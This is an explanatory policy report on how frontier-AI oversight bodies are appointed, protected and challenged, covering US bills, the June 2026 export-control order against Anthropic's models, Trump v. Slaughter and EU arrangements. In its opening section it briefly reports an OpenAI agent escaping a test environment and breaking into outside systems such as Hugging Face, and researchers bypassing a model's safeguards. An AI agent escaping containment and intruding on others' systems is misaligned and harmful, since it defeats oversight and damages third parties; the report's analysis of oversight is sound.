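# Who sits on oversight bodies for frontier AI: appointing, protecting, contesting and holding members to account

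## What these oversight bodies are and which exist in late 2026

An oversight body for frontier AI is a group outside a developer's management that reviews the developer's models or safety practices. Frontier models are the most capable AI models of their time, and frontier developers are the companies that train them. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in the lead, with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also building frontier models.

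Laws need a more precise threshold than that, and lawmakers base it on computing power, revenue or capability. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, sets its threshold at 10^26 computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A Utah bill that died this year used the same figure but reserved its heaviest duties for developers earning at least $500 million a year. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) use classified tests to set a threshold for hacking ability. Developers can count computing operations themselves, but they have to ask the government whether a model has passed the classified threshold.

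The strongest power an oversight body can hold is a veto over whether a developer trains a model, uses it inside the company or releases it. No independent body anywhere appears to hold this power by statute in early December 2026. American state laws fall well short of it. Those that Tam surveys in *United States* mostly require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and Illinois will add yearly independent audits from 2028. Three federal bills would go further: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, introduced in July and since revised; Senator Adam Schiff's new MONITOR Act; and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft. None was law on 4 December. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported that day that Congress had no clear consensus on which of the ideas in circulation could pass.

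### When a body can step in, and with what power

An oversight body can intervene when a model is trained, used internally or released. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes provisions for each stage. The draft SAFE AI Act would let CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models (renamed CAISSI this autumn), require a company to stay within limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow during training. It would also have government evaluators inside the companies test a model before staff could deploy it internally. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release.

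Release is the easiest of these points to police because everyone can see it happen. But models can do damage before release, when a body with authority only over releases has no say. In July an OpenAI agent running on two models, one of them an internal prototype, escaped from a test environment and broke into outside systems, including those of the AI software platform Hugging Face. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) add in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off for the test.

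The powers of these bodies range from weak to strong. An adviser gives an opinion, which the developer may ignore. An auditor checks the developer's practice against a standard and reports the result, but somebody else has to act on the report. Licensing means that nobody may proceed without permission. In this field, it can mean that a government licenses the model or that it licenses the firms that audit the developer. Blocking is the power to order a stop.

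The power to license models and the power to block them differ in what happens when the oversight body makes no decision. Under the MONITOR Act, a model can't be released without approval. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a company can carry on unless the commerce secretary suspends or restricts its work over an "imminent catastrophic risk" (quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent checking of AI companies, welcomed the FRONTIER Act but asked for tools that would let the government press companies to close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

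The default rule also determines the effect of vacant seats. Most boards have a quorum, the minimum number of members who must take part for a decision to count. If a licensing body loses its quorum, no new model can be released, whereas a body that can only block releases can no longer stop any. Anyone who wants models released quickly therefore has a motive to leave seats vacant on a body that can only block.

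### Five kinds of body

Government agencies are the natural holders of a veto because only a state can enforce one against an unwilling company. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security and leave suspension power with the commerce secretary.

An industry-funded standards body is usually a self-regulatory organisation, meaning a private body that makes and enforces rules under a government agency's supervision. The American model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees stockbrokers. Bloomberg reported in July that the Trump administration was considering a similar watchdog for frontier models, according to Lau and colleagues.

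If the FRONTIER Act passed, the under secretary would license competing private auditors, which the bill calls independent verification organisations (IVOs), to assess how developers handle risk. The government could revoke an IVO's licence if its work proved inadequate. IVOs would examine and report, while the Commerce Department would keep the power to suspend.

Companies can also create their own oversight bodies. On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments summarised in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Each company promised technical controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any faults. Business Standard's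 *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a common government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) reports that the companies now have until 31 December to hire the auditors, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January.

International panels have so far only advised. The best-known panel produces the International AI Safety Report, whose 2026 edition sorts the risks of frontier models into misuse, malfunction and wider social disruption. Governments can draw on its findings, but developers can ignore them without consequence.

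| Kind of body | Example | Who appoints it | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | Commerce Department under the FRONTIER Act, July version (proposed) | The president nominates the secretary; the Senate confirms | A company's AI development, in the face of imminent catastrophic risk |
| Industry-funded standards body | FINRA-style watchdog (under consideration in July 2026) | Not announced | Not announced |
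| Licensed private auditor | IVO under the FRONTIER Act (proposed) | It picks its own staff; the under secretary licenses it | Nothing directly |
| Body created by a company | Board committee under the White House accord (promised) | The company | Only what the company lets it stop |
| International panel | International AI Safety Report (active) | Governments and international organisations nominate its advisers | Nothing |

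### How the US government blocked models without a body

In June 2026 the US government forced two Anthropic models off the market and slowed the release of OpenAI's next model, both without a vote by any board or commission.

The Trump administration's first step was a voluntary scheme. In April Anthropic announced that its model Mythos was unusually good at hacking, and Trump responded with an executive order on 2 June. The order gave the work to sitting officials, chiefly the treasury secretary, the secretary of war (acting through the NSA) and the secretary of homeland security (acting through the government's cybersecurity agency). They had 60 days to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Developers and officials would choose those partners together. The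 administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but has not published it.

Section 3 of the order states that nothing in that section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. Section 5 preserves every agency's existing legal powers and gives nobody a right to enforce the order in court. The statement in Section 3 therefore did not limit the powers the Commerce Department already had, and a developer could not sue to enforce it.

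Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a week later, on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 went to a small group of partners with fewer safeguards, for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and senior officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to withdraw both models. Amodei refused, arguing that the bypass was too narrow to justify withdrawing them, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026).

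The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a licence to export the models or to give any foreign national access to them, wherever that person was. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specifics, and named the reported bypass as the likely cause. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported that the letter gave a different reason, the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere would obtain the models. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. If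 that unnamed source is right, the government issued the order three days after the release of a model it had approved.

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used that power. The department's export-control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the order and that none needed to, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

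It is doubtful that the statute extends that far. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, points out that export rules cover the "release" of technology to a foreigner, but a person who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer without seeing the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The Commerce Department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside those rules. One regulation in the letter also concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, while the order covered nearly all foreigners. The department could reply that rivals can train their own models on a frontier model's answers, so access amounts to gradual release. The essay argues that this is a stretch, because the rules already exempt compiled software, even though a determined engineer can take that apart too.

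The controls lasted 18 days. White House officials at first wanted a guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models, which security experts thought might be impossible. The department accepted less than that. On 26 June it restored access to Mythos 5 for about 100 vetted American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories. On 30 June it lifted the controls entirely, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), stops the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The company also found that every other model it tried, some much weaker, could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. Anthropic has an interest in that finding, but if it holds, the order removed very little danger.

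The terms of the settlement still apply after the controls have ended. According to DW, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these models and future ones. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company failed to meet its commitments.

OpenAI's case involved no legal order. On 26 June the company previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group instead of launching it openly, which it said it did at the government's request. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) put the group at around 20 companies whose participation the government had approved. OpenAI said only that it had "shared" their participation with the government. CAISI ran further tests, OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions, and the public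 launch was set for 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited a source who called this a green light from the administration. A White House official denied it, saying "No such permission is required or granted."

The Center for American Progress regards the two episodes together as de facto licensing, with the treatment of Anthropic serving as an implicit threat to everyone else. The evidence for the threat is circumstantial. OpenAI said it complied because a short delay was the surest route to a broad release, but a company that feared an order would say the same. Whether or not OpenAI feared one, a request gives outsiders nothing to appeal against.

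### Three questions about any such body

A cabinet secretary, whom the president can dismiss at any time, signed the order in June. Giving the same power to a body with its own members would help only if those members could refuse the president or the industry without losing their seats.

The appointing authority is the person or institution that chooses an oversight body's members. Its choices determine the body's composition, meaning who the members are, whom they represent and how the seats are divided. An appointing authority with a stake in the body's decisions can cause capture without breaking any rules. Capture is when a regulator serves the industry or the politicians it should be independent of.

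Members with for-cause protection can be removed only for stated faults such as neglect of duty. The alternative is removal at will, which the Supreme Court allowed for the heads of the Federal Trade Commission in *Trump v. Slaughter* this June. Staggered terms end in different years, which slows a takeover because no one president or board can fill all the seats at once.

Contestability concerns who can challenge an appointment, a removal or a decision the body has made. There was little of it in June. Four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to question the use of export-control powers (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Legion LegalTech, rather than Anthropic or Congress, brought the lawsuit that Lau and colleagues describe. The legal technology firm's developers in Canada had lost access to the models.

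## Choosing a legal form that can protect the members

Members can refuse a president only if they can keep their seats afterwards, and that depends on the body's legal form. Since 29 June 2026, the US president has probably been able to dismiss without giving a reason the members of any federal body that can refuse a developer a licence. Other legal forms can still protect members, but each leaves the body with less power.

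### What the Supreme Court decided in *Trump v. Slaughter*

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair competition and consumer deception. It has five seats with staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three members may belong to the same party. The 1914 law that created it lets the president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump dismissed its two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without accusing either of any of these. He told them that their continued service did not fit his administration's priorities. Slaughter, whom Trump had nominated in 2018, sued to get her seat back.

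She had a precedent on exactly her statute. In 1933 Franklin Roosevelt dismissed an FTC commissioner, William Humphrey, also without stating a cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for back pay. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), a unanimous Supreme Court ruled against Roosevelt. The justices reasoned that the FTC did "quasi-legislative" work when it helped Congress by making reports and filling in the details of a general standard, and "quasi-judicial" work when it helped the courts by judging cases. On that view the commission used no part of the executive power, so Congress could protect its members. Congress later created dozens of agencies on the same legal basis.

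In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court overruled that decision by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts based his argument on the clause of the Constitution that gives "the executive Power" to a single president. Congress creates officers because one person cannot carry out all the laws, but Roberts reasoned that the power they use is still the president's. If they could use it against the president's wishes, the country would have more than one executive. He concluded that the president must be able to remove them at will and that Congress cannot limit this by statute.

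He found that the FTC uses executive power when it writes rules that bind companies, when it investigates companies and decides cases against them in its own hearings, and when it sues in federal court on behalf of the United States and chooses which remedies to seek. His general test matters more than these examples to anyone designing a new agency. Under that test, an agency uses executive power whenever it carries out a command of Congress against private parties. He also rejected the older idea that a power can be only partly executive.

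The majority did not rule on several kinds of office. Some bodies that Congress creates hold no executive power, such as those Roberts mentioned that only investigate and inform. He set aside the Federal Reserve, which he treated in a separate opinion, and specialised federal courts such as the Tax Court, whose judges lack the life tenure of ordinary federal judges. He also did not rule on ordinary civil servants or on inferior officers, who answer to someone below the president. Jones Day's *SCOTUS* (2026) notes that the decision leaves room for arguments that the president can remove these officials too. There is less doubt about the heads of agencies, and DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) takes the ruling to cover most independent regulators.

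Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, disagreed. Because the Constitution has no clause on removing officers, she concluded that it leaves the matter to Congress and the president, who settled it together each time they passed and signed a law creating a commission. The majority relied heavily on a debate in the first Congress, in 1789, about who could dismiss the heads of the new departments. Sotomayor answered that the House was deciding whether the president had a removal power at all, not whether a statute could limit it. Most of the disagreement is over whether these are separate questions. Roberts thought they were the same, because if removal is part of the executive power, Congress can no more restrict it than it can restrict pardons.

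Sotomayor also pointed out that presidents already influence commissions by choosing the chair and shaping the budget, and that removal at will lets them undo the other safeguards as well. A president can get around a rule on party balance by dismissing everyone from the other party, and can end a seven-year term at any time. When the Court ruled, the FTC had two of its five commissioners left.

### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

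On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court let the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, keep the clause that allows the president to remove its governors only "for cause". Governors serve staggered 14-year terms. In August 2025 Trump tried to dismiss one of them, Lisa Cook, over alleged false statements on mortgage documents from before she joined the board. By five votes to four, the justices left in place an order that keeps her in office while she sues, because Trump had given her no proper notice or chance to respond. They did not decide whether he had good cause.

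Justice Clarence Thomas disputed in dissent that the clause was constitutional, though Trump's lawyers had not. Roberts answered him with the history of the early national banks. The first Congress chartered a national bank in 1791 whose directors answered only to private stockholders. Its successor, chartered in 1816, had 25 directors, five of whom the president appointed and could remove. Alexander Hamilton had argued that even the suspicion of political control would ruin such a bank's credit. Roberts saw the Federal Reserve as continuing the tradition of these banks and the founders' belief that politicians should not manipulate money.

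The majority also required "cause" to be something substantial, although Trump's lawyers had argued that it covers any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence. The Court said that judges should consider how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's work. Under that test, a president cannot satisfy a for-cause clause with a pretext, so a clause that survives is worth having.

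An AI regulator is unlikely to qualify for the same treatment. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) calls the Federal Reserve the only exception so far, and suggests that the Court may look for founding-era counterparts when other agencies seek an exception. Neither opinion mentions an eighteenth-century body that licensed dangerous technology independently of the president. Congress also could not simply give AI licensing to the Federal Reserve, because Roberts declined in a footnote to endorse giving it further regulatory powers that have only a weak connection to monetary policy.

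The exception may also be less secure than it looks. It rests on five votes in an interim ruling, and the dissenters in both cases attacked it. Sotomayor asked why only monetary policy should be kept at a distance from politics, when the Federal Reserve can also seek civil penalties of up to $1 million a day. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had joined the majority in *Slaughter*, saw serious tension between the two decisions. She asked whether all of the Federal Reserve's existing regulatory powers are close enough to monetary policy to count.

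### Applying the rulings to an AI licensing commission

Suppose Congress creates a five-member commission, and no frontier model may be released without a licence from it. The president nominates the members and the Senate confirms them for seven-year terms. The president may remove them only for neglect of duty or misconduct. The commission refuses to license a model. The president, without alleging any fault, then dismisses the members who voted against the licence, and they sue.

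A court would first consider the members' rank. They have no superior except the president, so they are principal officers, the group that *Slaughter* covers. The court would then look at what they did. In refusing the licence, they applied an act of Congress to a named company and stopped it from selling a product, which meets Roberts's test. The commission would also need every power on his list: to make rules on what counts as safe enough, hold hearings on individual applications, and sue developers that release without permission. The members could argue that they made a technical finding and used no executive power, but *Humphrey's Executor* depended on relabelling of that kind, and the Court has now rejected it. Sotomayor's list of agencies likely to lose their independence includes the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors and is perhaps the existing agency most like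 an AI licensing body.

The members' lawyers might next try one of the categories that Roberts left open. Congress could leave licensing to the Commerce Department and create a tribunal, modelled on the Tax Court, to hear appeals from developers. Its judges might keep for-cause protection. But in an earlier case, *Trump v. Wilcox* (2025), the Supreme Court thought it likely that the Merit Systems Protection Board uses considerable executive power, even though that board mostly judges disputes between civil servants and their agencies. The tribunal would also review only refusals, so it would have no cases to hear if the president told the department to approve every licence.

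Congress could instead give the decision to an inferior officer appointed by the commerce secretary. Supreme Court rulings in 1886 and 1988 upheld protections against removal for such officers. The Court has since described this exception to the president's removal power as covering officers with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority, which hardly fits someone who decides whether a frontier model goes on sale. Even if the protection held, the president could still fire the officer's superior at will, and that superior could normally overrule the officer.

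So the Court would probably strike down the for-cause clause and leave the rest of the commission's statute in force, as it has done with invalid clauses in earlier cases. The fixed term would then give members no protection because, as Roberts explained in *Cook*, when the president can remove an officer at will, the term only limits how long the officer can serve. The president would control a licensing power that Congress had meant for an independent body. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result in *Slaughter*, warned that Congress would find such a power hard to take back, because the president could veto the repeal and Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override the veto.

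Congress could instead write the law so that the licensing power lapses if a court strikes down the protection. That would stop a president from inheriting the veto, but it would also give a president who wanted no licensing an easy way to end it, by dismissing one member and winning the lawsuit.

Other safeguards remain lawful, including the Senate confirmation, quorums, supermajority votes and procedural duties listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). If a commission split three to two between the parties needed a supermajority to act, the president's side would need a vote from the other side. These rules can block action the president wants but cannot force action the president opposes. If a commission stalls, the default rule determines whether models stay off the market. The FRONTIER Act avoids the constitutional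 problem by leaving suspension to the commerce secretary, who has no removal protection.

### A president's promise to respect tenure

If Congress cannot protect members from removal by law, the president could publicly agree to remove them only for cause. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) suggested this in September in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, where he proposed a new agency, probably with five members. It would investigate developers, demand reports, write rules, impose civil penalties and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. He was unsure whether it should also license models. He saw a good argument for making the agency independent, but thought it unlikely, though not impossible, that Congress still has the power to do so. He conceded that nobody could enforce the president's agreement but thought it could still be important.

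Some evidence suggests that an unwritten understanding can work. The statute for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, has no for-cause clause. Gorsuch observed in *Slaughter* that this had generally not prevented the SEC from being independent, and courts assumed the protection existed. Both parties had reason to keep the custom because each expected to be out of power some day.

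However, *Humphrey's Executor* supported that custom and would not support a promise made now. A president could easily keep such a promise until the commission blocked something the president badly wanted released, which is when the members would need it. The promise would not bind the next president either. According to the Congressional Research Service, Trump has dismissed dozens of officials with statutory for-cause protection since January 2025, on the ground that such limits are unconstitutional. An administration that holds this view would have little reason to treat a weaker, voluntary limit as binding.

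A written regulation would give members somewhat firmer protection. In *United States v. Nixon* (1974), the Supreme Court held that a Justice Department regulation protecting the Watergate special prosecutor had the force of law while it remained in effect. The administration could have repealed it, but would have had to do so openly before acting. Whether a court would enforce such a regulation for principal officers after *Slaughter* is untested. At best, a president would have to repeal the regulation publicly before dismissing a member.

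### A body that only advises

A body with no power over companies is in a much safer legal position. Roberts wrote that Congress may still create independent agencies to assist it with its own functions. A panel that tests frontier models, investigates accidents and reports to Congress could fit that description, and its members could probably have for-cause protection.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, shows how much protection is possible. Its head, the comptroller general, serves a single 15-year term. Congress can remove the comptroller general by impeachment or, for listed causes, by joint resolution, and the president cannot do so alone. This arrangement also limits the office's powers. The Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that because Congress can remove the comptroller general, it may not give that officer the job of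 carrying out the laws.

The boundary is unclear for some agencies. Sotomayor listed the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, among the agencies that *Slaughter* may transform. The board may belong to the investigative category that Roberts reserved, but no court has yet held that it does. Attaching consequences to the panel's advice also creates risk. If the law forbids release until the panel has found a model safe, the panel is in effect licensing models, and the president can claim the right to dismiss its members. Requiring the commerce secretary to publish reasons for rejecting the panel's advice is less risky, because the secretary still makes the decision.

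A protected panel on frontier AI could therefore tell Congress and the public that a model was dangerous even if the president preferred silence, but it could not keep the model off the market.

### A state agency

*Slaughter* interprets the article of the US Constitution that creates the presidency, so it does not govern state officers. Each state decides how far its governor controls its regulators. The members of California's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates power and telephone companies, serve staggered six-year terms under the state constitution. The legislature can remove a member only for incompetence, neglect of duty or corruption, and only by a two-thirds vote of each house. The Illinois constitution lets the governor remove appointees for similar faults. A state could give the same protection to an AI commission with real licensing power.

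A protected commission is safer if it is established in the state constitution, because a later law can undo an ordinary law that creates one. Few states could give such a commission much influence, but California could give it more than most, because the largest American developers have their headquarters there and could hardly give up its market.

The main danger to a state commission comes from the federal government. Congress can override state AI laws, and developers can argue in court that a single state's licence burdens trade across the whole country. The commission could refuse permission for a release, but it could do nothing about a federal order like the one that took Anthropic's models off the market in June.

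### A private body under federal supervision

If the problem with a federal commission is that its members are federal officers, Congress could try to keep them outside the government. The United States has tried this in financial regulation in two ways, with different results.

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after a series of accounting scandals, to inspect and discipline the firms that audit listed companies. Under the statute, it is a private nonprofit corporation and not a government agency. The SEC appoints its five members and, under the original law, could remove them only for good cause. The president, in turn, was understood to need cause to remove SEC commissioners. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court held that these two layers of protection left the president with too little control. It struck down the board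 members' protection, so the SEC can now remove them at will.

The private label made no difference because both sides in the case accepted that the board was part of the government for constitutional purposes. The Court had explained in a 1995 case about the passenger railway Amtrak why a label may not matter. A corporation counts as part of the government when the government creates it by special law to pursue public aims and keeps permanent power to appoint most of its directors. After *Slaughter*, the president can also dismiss SEC commissioners at will, so the whole chain of command over auditors now leads to the president.

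FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator that the Trump administration has considered as a model for AI, by contrast grew out of an association that brokers founded in 1939, and the government does not choose its board. In April 2026 a federal judge in Washington, Beryl Howell, rejected a claim by the brokerage Alpine Securities that FINRA's officers must answer to the president. Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality* quotes her conclusion that no FINRA employee or board member is an officer of the United States. If her ruling stands, the president has no authority to dismiss them.

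Howell could reach this result because the SEC can change or delete any FINRA rule and review almost any penalty. FINRA had earlier tried to expel Alpine through a fast procedure that would have shut the firm out of the industry before the SEC reviewed the case. In a November 2024 ruling in the same dispute, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, blocked the expulsion until the SEC could review it. The judges thought Alpine was likely to succeed in arguing that Congress cannot give a private body such power without government oversight. FINRA later changed its rules to require the review.

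Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire* describes the challengers' argument as a dilemma: either FINRA is private and has too much public power, or it is part of the government and its hearing officers lack a proper appointment and are beyond the president's control. No court has fully accepted the argument, but it is gaining support. One appeals judge wrote in March that self-regulation stopped being voluntary in 1983, when Congress made membership compulsory for brokers. Two FINRA member firms and their chief executive brought a broader challenge in Delaware in April. Alpine announced an appeal against Howell's ruling, which came two months before *Slaughter*. In July the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market law firm, argued in a brief in another case that the Constitution forbids "privatizing the presidency".

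An AI watchdog built like FINRA could therefore protect its members from the president but could not have a final veto. It could refuse to certify a model, subject to review by the Commerce Department. A short hold on the model's launch during that review might survive in court. According to the blog Notice & Comment, the D.C. Circuit treated expulsion as special because the firm would have to close and later review could not undo the damage, whereas a developer delayed by two weeks could still launch. That argument is untested for AI, and a rival could release its own model during the delay.

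The president could still dismiss the reviewing official at will. If the president disliked the watchdog's decisions, the department could also reverse them or rewrite the rules behind them, without anyone being dismissed. The independent verification organisations in the FRONTIER Act would be in a similar position, because the government could revoke their licences even though it could not dismiss their staff.

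### Europe protects data regulators but not the AI Office

European Union law starts from nearly the opposite principle, at least for personal data. The EU treaties require data protection to be supervised by independent authorities, and a 1995 directive required member states to let them act with "complete independence". In 2010, in *Commission v Germany* (C-518/07), the EU Court of Justice considered the German states' supervision of the authorities that oversaw private companies' use of data. Germany argued that the authorities needed independence only from those companies, and that democracy required a government answerable to parliament to supervise them. The Court rejected both arguments and held that the mere risk of political influence over decisions was enough to breach the directive. It added that a government might have its own interest in lax enforcement, for example as a business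 partner of the companies or as a user of their databases. Governments that buy frontier models could have a similar interest in lax oversight of the companies that develop them.

*Commission v Hungary* (C-288/12) applied the principle to a term of office. András Jóri became Hungary's data protection commissioner in 2008 for six years. At the end of 2011, nearly three years before his term was due to end, the government replaced his office with a new authority under a different head. Hungary said it was only reorganising. In 2014 the Court accepted that a state may redesign its institutions, but held that it must let the incumbent serve the full term unless the law's own grounds for early removal apply. Otherwise the threat of losing office could lead a regulator to obey the government in advance. A fixed term therefore guarantees an EU data regulator a minimum time in office, but for most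 American commissioners it now only limits how long they can serve.

Neither judgment protects the people who supervise frontier models in Europe, because both rest on rules specific to data protection and the EU treaties contain no equivalent for AI. The European Commission set up the AI Office in 2024 inside its department for digital policy, and the AI Act defines the office as a function of the Commission. The Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine one that refuses. The office does the preparatory work, but its staff are Commission officials, so the Commission can instruct them and move them to other posts.

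The Commission has some independence, because the treaties forbid its members to take instructions from national governments. But a commissioner must resign if the Commission's president asks, and the Commission both enforces the AI Act and promotes Europe's AI industry. EU lawmakers could move enforcement to a separate agency with protected members, but since *Meroni v High Authority* (1958) the Court of Justice has limited how much discretion the EU can give to outside bodies. The Court relaxed this limit in 2014 for a financial regulator with closely defined powers that courts could review. An agency that decided case by case whether a model was too dangerous to sell would need similarly precise criteria.

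| Legal form | Powers it can hold | Protection from removal |
|---|---|---|
| US federal licensing commission | Rules, licences, penalties and lawsuits | Probably none that a court would enforce |
| The same commission with a president's promise | The same | Political only; a successor owes it nothing |
| US federal tribunal for licence appeals | Upholding or reversing another agency's refusal | Open; the Supreme Court reserved the question for specialised courts |
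| US federal advisory or investigative body | Tests, investigations and reports | For-cause protection is probably lawful |
| US state commission | Licences within the state, unless federal law overrides them | Whatever the state constitution allows, including for-cause protection |
| Private body with a government-appointed board (PCAOB) | Rules and discipline under SEC control | None; the SEC can remove members at will |
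| Private body that the government does not appoint (FINRA) | Rules and discipline, subject to SEC review | The president cannot dismiss members, on a ruling that Alpine planned to appeal |
| EU data protection authority | Binding orders and fines | Full term, except on legal grounds for early removal |
| EU AI Office | Groundwork for the Commission, which can seek a model's withdrawal and impose fines | No separate protection; staff answer to the Commission |

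## Appointing the members: selectors, qualifications, terms and votes

A body's legal form determines who can dismiss its members, but the choice of members depends on its appointment rules. Those rules have mattered more in American federal agencies since *Slaughter*, because a president who can remove commissioners at will must still replace them as the statute requires, and the replacement may be the only step anyone else can block.

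### What the current texts provide

Most proposals before Congress contain very little on appointments. One line in the definitions of the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) creates an under secretary of commerce for AI security, "who shall be appointed by the Secretary". None of the nine sections described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* gives the under secretary a fixed term, a list of qualifications or a budget.

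Besides licensing auditors, the under secretary would write the rules on developers' safety frameworks, receive reports of safety incidents, and have the power to raise the thresholds that determine which developers the law covers. Three sets of regulations would be due 180 days after the bill became law, so the commerce secretary would have to choose somebody quickly.

All the existing under secretaries of commerce need the Senate's consent, so the omission here is odd. The omission may be left over from an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act. That draft put CAISI under a director whom the secretary appoints, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*. The sponsors later moved the work to an under secretary and seem to have kept the method of appointment. An older bill, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence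 Act of 2024* (2024), would have set up a review office in the same department. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that supported the bill, says in *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* that the office's head would have needed Senate confirmation.

Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists changes on state laws, incident reporting and audits of AI systems that help build their successors, but none on appointments. Hashim and colleagues find that the revised bill, the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, but they do not describe how its head would be chosen. The press release announcing the SAFE AI outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office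 of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), does not describe this either. In it, Representative Don Beyer said that the sponsors were still seeking comments on the text, so an appointment clause could still be added.

Under Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, a framework and not yet a bill, Congress would approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, and a new National AI Charter Authority would approve smaller ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that a bipartisan council of state attorneys general would advise the authority, but does not report who would run it.

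California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, was far more specific. It would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the state's rules on which models the law covered and how auditors should check them. Newsom is now considering stronger powers than the bill contained. Recommendations he released on 18 November would let the state order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The article does not name the office that would give the order.

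Two panels that only advise have the most detailed appointment rules now in force. The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, who can alert the AI Office when they suspect a general-purpose model poses a serious risk across the Union. The UN General Assembly created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to publish yearly assessments of the evidence. A dash in the table marks a point that the accounts named above do not cover.

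| Text | Who chooses | Seats and terms | Limits on who may serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Commerce secretary | One under secretary, no fixed term | None in the clause that creates the post |
| FRONTIER Act, November revision | — | Regulator in the Commerce Department | — |
| MONITOR Act | — | Regulator in the Commerce Department | — |
| SAFE AI Act, outline and draft | — | Regulator in the Commerce Department; the secretary could block a release | — |
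| National AI Charter Act (framework) | — | New charter authority; Congress decides on the largest companies | — |
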